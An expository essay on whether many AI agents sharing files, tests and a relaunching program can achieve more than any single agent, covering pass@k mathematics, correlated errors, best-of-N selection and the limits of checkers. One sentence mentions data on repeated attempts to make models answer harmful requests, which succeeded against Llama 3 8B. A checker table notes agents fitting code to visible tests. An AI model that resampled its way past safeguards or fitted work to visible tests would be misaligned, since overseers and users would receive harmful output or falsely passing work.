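# Repeated trial and error by many AI agents: whether persistent infrastructure makes a group more capable than its members

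## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task. Researchers and companies now set many agents, sometimes a hundred or more, to work on one task and let them leave files for each other. Such a group may produce results that none of its agents would have produced alone, even though the underlying model stays the same. The argument for this is that the files an agent saved, the tests it had to pass and the program that starts the next agent all remain after it stops.

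For example, a company might want to move an old payroll program into a modern programming language. The work has twenty stages, each of which builds on the code from the one before and has its own automatic tests. If an agent gets a stage right one time in ten and a failure ends its run, completing all twenty stages in one unbroken run would take about a hundred billion billion runs. If a program instead saves the code to a folder whenever a stage passes its tests, and starts the next agent from that point, the job takes about two hundred attempts at a stage, even though the agents are no better than before.

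### The parts

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe the loop an agent runs. The model produces text that names an action, such as a shell command, and gives its details. An ordinary computer program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then produces its next action, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches the limit of its budget. An attempt is one such run, at either a whole task or one stage of it.

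A fixed model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works. Its output still varies from run to run because it chooses words partly at random, so an agent can fail at a task and later succeed with the same instructions. But according to *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, a model keeps only what the program around it puts back into its prompt, and the prompt has a limited length. An agent that starts today has no record of yesterday's solution to stage seven unless it was saved to a file.

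That file sits in a shared store, which is anything that several agents can read and write and that outlasts each of them. In the payroll case the store is a folder, but it can also be a log, a database or a forum. The tests are an example of a checker, which is any test that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt (called a "verifier" in much of the literature). When a checker passes a failed attempt as a success, the error is a false acceptance. The store, the checker and the program that launches new attempts together make up the persistent infrastructure.

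A budget is the total that the agents may use. Two methods can rank differently depending on whether the budget is measured in agents, hours, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, count agents that each run for the same fixed time. A hundred agents working alone therefore use the same budget as ten teams of ten, however many tokens each group uses.

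### Five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some attempts succeed at something.
2. A checker can tell the successes from the failures.
3. Agents can climb the task in steps, and a step holds once an agent has reached it.
4. Results outlast the agents that produced them, and later agents find and use them.
5. The gain is larger than the cost of coordination and the loss of variety together.

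If all five hold, the group does what no single member could. The payroll project stalls or stops being worth its price if any one of them is missing.

Suppose first that the agents' chance at stage seven is zero instead of one in ten. The folder then never gets past six stages, however many agents the company pays for. So "something" in the first premise is too weak to support the conclusion. At every point the group reaches, some agent must have a real chance at the next step, given everything already in the store. A weak agent is one whose single attempt at a task rarely or never succeeds, and the argument only helps if success at a given step is rare, not impossible. It still applies in many cases, because an agent with no chance of completing the whole task in one attempt can have a reasonable chance at each of its parts.

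*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the need for a checker with an imagined safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. Someone who turns the dials blindly has to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the lock is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct number, the average falls to five hundred tries. The clicks account for the whole difference, since the person turning the dials is no more skilled than before. Simon drew the general lesson that a search becomes selective through feedback from its environment.

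A sceptic could object that the ability that seems to belong to the group may belong to whoever wrote the payroll tests and divided the work into twenty stages. This is largely fair for the payroll case. The objection has less force when the problem comes with its own check, as when the goal is to make a program faster and a clock can measure its speed. Either way, the group depends on how reliable the checks are. If broken code passes at stage five, later agents build the remaining fifteen stages on it.

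Simon's other illustration is about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about a thousand parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts that stay together, so he loses only a little work at each call. Simon says partial results play the same role in problem solving as these subassemblies, provided they are recognisable progress towards the goal. Others can build on a partial result, such as a finding, a piece of code or a completed step.

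Many tasks give no sign of partial progress, like a safe that doesn't click when part of the combination is right. In others, a step can seem sound when it isn't. A database layout chosen at stage three may pass every test but make stage fifteen impossible, and the group then has to undo earlier work before it can continue.

For the fourth premise, keeping a result is easier than getting agents to use it. *Phronix* points out that an agent has to work out again anything the harness doesn't show the model. A file that no agent opens is therefore no more useful than a missing one. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this failure in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work alongside each other. The agents wrote up their lessons and later rediscovered the same ones, and a search function for the project's history did not stop this.

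Sharing work also takes time and tokens, because agents have to read, write and wait for each other, and this leaves less for the work itself. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a coordination tax. Less visibly, sharing can reduce variety. Ten agents that cannot see each other may well try several different approaches, but if they all read the same folder, they may all drop their own and copy whichever looks best at the moment, which is known as herding. If that approach leads nowhere, the group has used the resources of ten agents to explore about as much as one would have alone.

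A closely related argument appears in the study of human culture. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, a review of research in that field, sets out four minimum requirements: behaviour changes, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats to produce successive improvements. These largely match the first four premises, but they leave out cost, which must be included for agents that run on a budget.

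### Three meanings of "stronger"

A group can be stronger than its members by being faster, by being more reliable, or by achieving results that no member achieves alone. Only the third is the conclusion of the argument. A group can have any one of these advantages without the others, but they often occur together, so it is easy to present evidence for one as evidence for another.

If any member of a group could do the work alone, the group only gets it done faster. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University told IBM that N agents can finish a task N times as fast as one, if the task splits into simultaneous streams and the coordination is right. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, an essay on how scientists coordinate their work, gives the example of a group of women shelling peas. Ten women empty the basket sooner than one, but they would shell just as many peas in ten separate rooms,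 and each of them could shell any pea in the basket.

Using several agents can improve reliability alone. Suppose an agent repairs a certain software fault in three out of ten attempts, and each attempt takes an hour. If ten copies try separately during the same hour and a checker picks out a repair that works, the chance of having one at the end of the hour rises from 30 per cent to about 97 per cent. A successful repair still takes an hour, and any of the ten copies might have found it.

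A group can extend its reach without becoming faster or more reliable. A team of agents might work for three weeks on a mathematical proof, adding intermediate results to a common file, and perhaps only one such team in five would ever finish. That would make a slow and unreliable service, but if no agent working alone ever finishes, a team that does has done something its members could not do alone. Researchers on human culture call the build-up of beneficial changes over time the ratchet effect, and *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes cumulative culture as change that goes beyond what individuals can reach on their own.

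The claim that "no member could" do what the group does is always relative to a budget. A single payroll agent could clear twenty stages in a row, but the chance is so small that no one would pay for enough runs to see it. The claim also depends on what counts as a member. If a program restarted one agent two hundred times with the same folder, that agent would also finish the payroll project, only later than a group that tried each stage in parallel. In that example, the saved stages and the tests make it possible to finish the project, while having more agents makes the work faster. Anyone who credits the group has to show that it adds something beyond the folder, such as a wider range of approaches.

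Reach in this sense compares a group with its own members. Whether the group also matches a single agent built on a stronger model is a separate question that depends on the task.

### Training and division of labour

Developers also retain their models' successes through training. In STaR and ReST-EM, two training methods that *ENGRAM* (2026) summarises, a model generates solutions, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model learns from the rest. This process also combines attempts, a check and retention, but it puts the gain into the model's weights, so the next agent has it without opening a file. With a fixed model, the gain stays in the store. If the payroll folder were emptied, the group would be back at stage one, with agents as weak as on the first day.

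*ENGRAM* makes the same distinction in its comparison of methods, separating updates to the weights from outside experience that agents retrieve. The payroll folder would fit neither category, because the comparison leaves out stores that serve a single task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) calls an agent whose weights stay fixed a "frozen-weights agent" and notes a practical advantage, that an organisation can pass what one agent has learned to any of its others. Some systems use both methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on the rewards of a whole collective, whose members post on message boards and build on each other's results. An improvement in that system may come from the weights or from the boards, so it cannot by itself support a claim about fixed models.

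Division of labour is a more familiar reason why groups outdo individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to working in parallel and to diversity through specialisation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a possible "patchwork" of AI agents with complementary skills that route each task to whichever agent is best at it. Such a patchwork can do what no member can because its members know different things; one might know the law and another the accounts. The five premises don't require members to differ in this way, so they could all be copies of one model.

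The premises also do not require the group to have goals of its own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent", with capabilities and goals that no individual system has. If the argument is sound, a group can gain such capabilities without such goals, with only a folder, a set of tests and a program that keeps starting agents.

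Polanyi used a giant jigsaw puzzle to distinguish splitting a task from sharing results. If the pieces are divided among the helpers, almost nothing fits, because neighbouring pieces lie in different piles. If every helper has a complete set, the group will not do much better than its best member. Helpers with complete sets are like independent agents, which work on the same task without seeing each other's results. Polanyi's solution was to let everyone work on one puzzle in full view, so that each piece placed shows the others where the next might go. Agents that share results in this way while they work are a team. Park and colleagues, who cite Polanyi, ask whether communication between agents can offer more than parallel work does. They compare a team with the best result from the same number of independent agents, each with the same resources, so that extra attempts alone cannot explain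 a difference. The jigsaw is an especially favourable case for sharing, however, because everyone can see whether a piece fits, and a piece stays in place once it does.

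## What repeated independent attempts can reach

The simplest way to use many agents is to run each one independently on the whole task and keep any success. The result then depends only on the first premise, that some attempts succeed. We assume for now that a reliable checker recognises any success, so one is enough.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

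1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success and 459 to have a 99 per cent chance. After a hundred attempts, there is still a 37 per cent chance that all of them have failed. For small p, an even chance takes about 0.7/p attempts and a 99 per cent chance about 4.6/p, so an agent with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts.

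Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate it from trials. The obvious method is to run the agent n times, count the s successes and put s/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, showed that this method is biased. They used a different estimator:

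1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in one run out of ten, and someone wants to estimate its chance of at least one success in five attempts. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, 126 leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 50 per cent. Over many repetitions of the experiment, this method is right on average, because any particular group of k runs fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. The obvious method, which puts the observed success rate of 10 per cent into 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 41 per cent and is too low on average. The chance of at least one success climbs steeply while p is small and then levels off, so an underestimate of p lowers the result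 by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

Even a good estimator is imprecise with a small number of runs. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed eleven independent attempts by a language model at a problem that takes seven steps, each with its own mathematical insight. One attempt was correct, which is consistent with a chance of success per attempt, p, of anywhere from about 0.2 to 41 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Reaching an even chance of another success might therefore take anywhere from two to three hundred attempts.

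### Why an average misleads

Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Researchers often call it pass@k. Estimates of coverage based on an agent's average success rate can be badly wrong.

Suppose half the tasks in a set have a p of 10 per cent and the other half have a p of zero. A hundred attempts at each task will solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 50 per cent. The average p is 5 per cent, and putting that into the formula gives over 99 per cent. The correct method is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because averaging p first overestimates coverage unless every task is equally hard.

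Success rates vary widely across real tasks. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 short programming problems, and the three they gave as examples had success rates of 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent per attempt. A hundred attempts are almost certain to solve the first two but have only a 39 per cent chance of solving the third. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, a hundred attempts each would have solved practically all of them.

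Current agents show the same gap. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws in real software, with no hint about where the flaws were. Each agent made four independent attempts at every task. The last column below applies the formula to the average for one attempt, as if all the tasks were equally hard.

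| Agent | One attempt | Four attempts | Four attempts, forecast from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% |

Repeated attempts help an agent most when its results vary between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, failed all four on 52, and had mixed results on the other 66, which account for all of its gain. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 44 tasks and gained less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks and was ahead of GPT-6 Astra after four attempts, although it was well behind after one.

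The gain from extra attempts can also shrink quickly. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software tasks with a visual component, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 29 game tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. With so few tasks the exact figures mean little, but the third attempt added far less than the second.

### Thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) took repetition much further. Its models are now old, but few experiments have made so many attempts at each task. The tasks were two sets of mathematical word problems, a set of formal proofs, programming-contest problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs in open-source software. The models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a whole agent run with tools and the limit was 250. Every attempt at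 a problem used the same prompt and settings, so attempts differed only through randomness in the model's choice of words.

| Tasks | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| MATH, word problems | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

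The result on SWE-bench Lite beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43 per cent. It is also the most convincing result in the table, because a repair has to pass the software's own tests, which it is unlikely to do by luck.

The 57 per cent for Pythia-160M, a very small model, deserves more suspicion. The word problems were graded only on the final answer, which was often a short number that a model may eventually guess. Guessing can greatly inflate coverage. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, ten random guesses per question cover 94 per cent of the questions. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct answers and found over 90 per cent of them sound, but those solutions came from a much stronger model on easier problems, so they don't show whether Pythia's were sound.

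The study also compared costs on SWE-bench Lite, where five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt each with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39, and one each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. Whether more attempts with a smaller model worked better depended on the task. For the same amount of computation, a small Llama model covered more of the word problems than a large one, but on CodeContests the large model almost always covered more.

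The comparison is similar on CWE-bench at November 2026 prices. Four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 16 cents per task, and at least one of them succeeds on 73.6 per cent of the tasks, while a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 and solves 67.1 per cent. In both comparisons, the user saves money only if they can identify the attempt that worked.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

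On any one task, the chance that all attempts so far have failed shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each new attempt. Brown and colleagues found a much slower decline when they averaged over many tasks. The negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of unsolved tasks when coverage is high, fell roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Under a power law, each further reduction by the same factor takes ten times as many attempts.

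*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. Easy tasks are solved early. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those whose p is around 1/k or smaller, so the shape of the curve depends on how many very hard tasks the set contains. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 per cent after 9 attempts, 1 per cent after 99 and 0.1 per cent after 999. Each task's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially, but the average falls more slowly because the harder tasks remain.

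They also proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). The even spread has b = 1. With a smaller b, more tasks have p close to zero, and coverage rises more slowly.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the Pythia models' attempts at 128 of the word problems, and data on repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests. In both datasets, the individual tasks followed exponentials. The average for one model in the second dataset, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The explanation accounts for this exception because every harmful request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no very hard cases to slow the average down.

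The power law therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it appears so often because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more interested in results that show a neat pattern. A company can't assume its own tasks will follow the curve from a published benchmark.

A curve based on a few attempts also can't be safely extended to many. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues to see how much 16 attempts per task reveal about 1,000. For Llama-3-70B on the word problems, about 3.1 per cent of tasks were still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The results from 16 attempts per task were consistent with any share from 0.003 to 7.6 per cent, and adding more tasks would not have narrowed this range.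 The range is so wide because tasks with a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt look the same after 16 attempts as tasks with a one in a hundred thousand chance, since both have almost certainly failed every time. After 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success and the second a 1 per cent chance. With 64 attempts per task, the range shrank to between 3.08 and 3.19 per cent.

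### The best score out of N

Many tasks have a score instead of a pass or a fail, such as how fast a program runs. The usual method is then best-of-N, which means running N independent attempts and keeping the one the checker scores highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

In a normal distribution, the chance of scoring more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N attempts should lie near the x where this chance is one in N, and solving e^(−x²/2) = 1/N gives the formula x = √(2 ln N).

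The approximation has the right shape but overstates the gain for practical numbers of attempts. For ten attempts it gives 2.1σ, while the exact gain is about 1.5σ. The exact gain is about 2.5σ for a hundred attempts and 3.2σ for a thousand. Suppose agents speed up a program by 20 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten attempts would be about 28 per cent, the best of a hundred 33 per cent and the best of a thousand 36 per cent. The last 900 attempts add less than four points. A result six standard deviations above the mean, or 50 per cent in this example, would take about a billion attempts.

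The formula may still be a fair guide when scores are not normally distributed, because the best of N depends mainly on the upper tail, which can still be close to normal. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found this pattern in the scores of language-model answers, which were often skewed overall. If the score has a ceiling, as the percentage of tests passed does, more attempts cannot raise the best score above it. Wang and colleagues apply the same mathematics of the expected maximum to teams of agents.

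### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model share the same training, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and make the same mistakes. If one copy fails at a task, another will probably fail too, even though neither has influenced the other. This is consistent with the formula for k attempts, which requires the attempts to be independent for a given task. They are, since the copies have the same p and their results differ only by chance.

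However, if we don't know p, each failure is evidence that the task is hard. In the set where half the tasks have a p of 10 per cent and half have a p of zero, fifty failures at one task reduce the chance that it is solvable from 50 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so a fifty-first attempt is hardly worth making.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured luck and common error separately. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. After they subtracted the model's typical error on each question, the correlation was close to zero, as expected if only luck remains.

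A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent answers, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For thirty answers at 0.906, it gives 1.1. Consistent with this, averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. Averaging is a harsh test of repetition because it discards the unusually good answer that a checker would keep. But a model's answers to the same question varied little, so even a perfect checker would often have gained little by choosing the best one. The models were also small by current standards.

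Making the output more random can help when there are many attempts. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes each attempt a little worse but increases the variety among them, and for coverage, only one has to be right. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that temperature changed the error of their averages by about 1 per cent at most.

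Another option is to mix models. On CWE-bench, the three leading agents each solved between 193 and 198 tasks with four attempts per task, and together they solved 226. Part of that increase comes from having twelve attempts instead of four, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not run one agent twelve times for comparison. All eleven agents together made 44 attempts at each of the 250 tasks and left 20 unsolved.

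Different models also make many of the same mistakes.

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. The two picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on one benchmark, where chance would give 33 per cent. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or the same architecture.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes.
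- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Even so, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Mixing models therefore widens coverage, but by much less than the number of models suggests.

### Tasks with no chance of success

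If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every k. It is hard to know that p is zero, because a long run of failures only sets an upper limit on it. After n attempts without a success, p is probably below about 3/n. Singh and Singh count 87 CodeContests problems out of 140 that Llama-3-70B never solved in 10,000 attempts, so p is probably below about 0.03 per cent for each. It may be zero for many of them, but faulty tests can also cause failures. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of those problems the tests rejected some of the correct solutions.

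The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath illustrates both difficulties. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. One run solved 29 per cent of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46 per cent. Doubling the number of runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling it from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another hundred times each, and it solved none of them.

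From this pattern, Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems GPT-5 solves would level off below 50 per cent with further runs. The extra attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, since 132 failures on a problem only rule out a chance of success above about 2 per cent per attempt. Epoch AI makes the same point with an imagined problem of ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, even though the problem is within its reach.

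Some of the problems may also have been impossible because their answer keys were wrong, and repeated attempts can match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

Better models have since gone far beyond what GPT-5 reached by repetition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected version of the main set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier. The corrections explain some of the rise, since they raised scores for all models, but the low ceiling in 2025 was largely due to GPT-5's own limits.

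Spending more on a weaker model does not remove such a ceiling. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000 and solved none, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The reviewers graded only submitted proofs, so the Kimi system may have produced a correct proof and discarded it. However, they judged the system generally less capable than the best model of December 2025.

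A weak agent with no chance of solving a problem can gain one if its situation changes. In Epoch AI's collection of FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in any run. It was the only system that could search the web, and some of the problems require obscure knowledge. The 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one such problem.

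## Telling a success from a failure

High coverage only helps a user who knows which attempt to keep. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed data from Brown and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98 per cent of the problems, but the model's most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent. To close that gap, a checker must be able to tell successes from failures, which is the second premise.

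### From proof checkers to votes

The task largely determines which checkers are available. The table lists common ones, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Checker | What it does | How a failed attempt can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Verifies each step of a proof in a formal language | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Hidden tests | Run the code on cases the agent has not seen | The tests miss a case |
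| Measured score | Records a quantity such as running time | The measurement is noisy or leaves out something important |
| Visible tests | Run the code on cases the agent can read | The agent fits its code to those cases |
| Model judge | Reads the attempt and gives a verdict | The judge finds the mistake convincing |
| Majority vote | Picks the answer that most attempts share | Most attempts make the same mistake |

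The order can vary by case, since thorough visible tests catch more errors than a few hidden ones. Hidden tests exist mainly in benchmarks, where they determine the final grade and agents can't use them to choose between attempts.

Measured scores have a less obvious weakness. Picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If ten programs are equally fast and each timing has a random error of about 2 per cent, the apparent winner will look about 3 per cent faster than it is. Timing the winner again gives an unbiased figure.

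### How often an accepted attempt is right

Suppose a checker passes every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. If an attempt is correct with probability p, it is correct and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, 10,000 attempts produce 100 correct results and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct result and 2 per cent of the wrong ones will accept 298 results, of which 198 are wrong. Only about a third of the results it accepts are correct, even though it judges 98 per cent of all results correctly.

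With the same checker, an agent that succeeds one time in ten has 85 per cent of its accepted attempts right, compared with 98 per cent for an agent that succeeds half the time. For the weaker agent to reach 98 per cent, the checker could pass only about one wrong attempt in 5,000. Agents that rarely succeed therefore need both more repetition and a checker that accepts fewer wrong attempts.

More attempts do not solve this. If the user submits an attempt chosen at random from those that passed, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one after N attempts is

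(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + (1 − p)f.

Here s is the chance that a single attempt passes. The bracket is the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes, and p/s is the formula for accepted attempts again. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result levels off at p/s. For the weak agent above, the figures are:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the submitted attempt is right |
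|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

With ten attempts, the checker's errors hardly matter because usually no attempt passes. With a thousand, the agent has almost certainly produced a correct attempt, but the user still submits a wrong one two times out of three. If the checker also rejected half of the correct attempts, the limit on the user's success rate would fall from 34 to 20 per cent.

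### A ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that come with their own tests. They used those tests as the checker. To decide whether an accepted program was really correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add much more extensive tests written by other researchers for the same tasks. They drew at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

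The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

They then compared each model's accepted programs with a single attempt by GPT-4o. More attempts do not make an accepted program more likely to be right, so a weaker model cannot match GPT-4o by trying again if its accepted programs are right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget.

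Most false acceptances come from hard tasks, which an average over all tasks doesn't show. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58 per cent of the tasks as easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The original tests passed about a quarter of the wrong programs. With these values, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance that an accepted program is right on an easy task, but only a 37 per cent chance on a hard one. After two rejected attempts, about 97 per cent of the tasks still open are hard, so a larger share of the programs accepted on later attempts are wrong.

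Telling a success from a failure matters most when a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for accepting an incorrect one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even if computation cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

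The result is solid, but it reflects the quality of these tests as much as resampling itself. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and these poorly tested tasks account for much of the effect. Adding the missing tests raises the limit on what resampling can achieve with the same model.

The formula also treats f as the same for every agent, although a weak agent's mistakes may be easier to catch. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests passed only 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small, old model, but 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions and found the same tendency when models judged the answers. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter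 versions of Gemma 2 shrank by three quarters.

Tests catch a larger share of weak agents' errors, but this may not make up for how many more errors they make. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the tests pass 1.5 per cent of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and the tests pass 31 per cent of its wrong programs. Of the programs accepted, 88 per cent of the weak model's and 97 per cent of the strong model's would be correct.

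### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N, which keeps the attempt with the highest score, can fail even if correct attempts score higher on average. Suppose half of all attempts are correct. Their scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, while those of wrong attempts average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. A correct attempt will usually outscore a wrong one. Above 90, however, wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by about 120 to 1. About four of every 2,000 attempts will score that high, so the highest-scoring attempt among 2,000 is almost certainly wrong.

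*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct attempts and the highest-scoring wrong ones. More attempts can keep improving the choice or eventually make it worse, depending on how the scores of correct and wrong attempts are distributed.

An alternative is to set a pass mark and keep trying until an attempt reaches it. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proved that this is more accurate than best-of-N for the same computation, but that both approach the same accuracy as the budget grows. It also proved that results from small budgets generally cannot predict those from large ones, so a scoring method that works well on ten attempts may fail on ten thousand.

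### When a majority is right

Majority voting needs no tests or judge. Its classical justification is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If voters choose between two answers independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 such voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

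When many answers are possible, the correct one only needs to be more common than any other to win a vote. A correct answer that appears in 30 per cent of attempts wins easily if seven wrong answers appear in 10 per cent each. But if a single wrong answer appears in 40 per cent of attempts, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always choose it, even though one attempt alone is right 30 per cent of the time.

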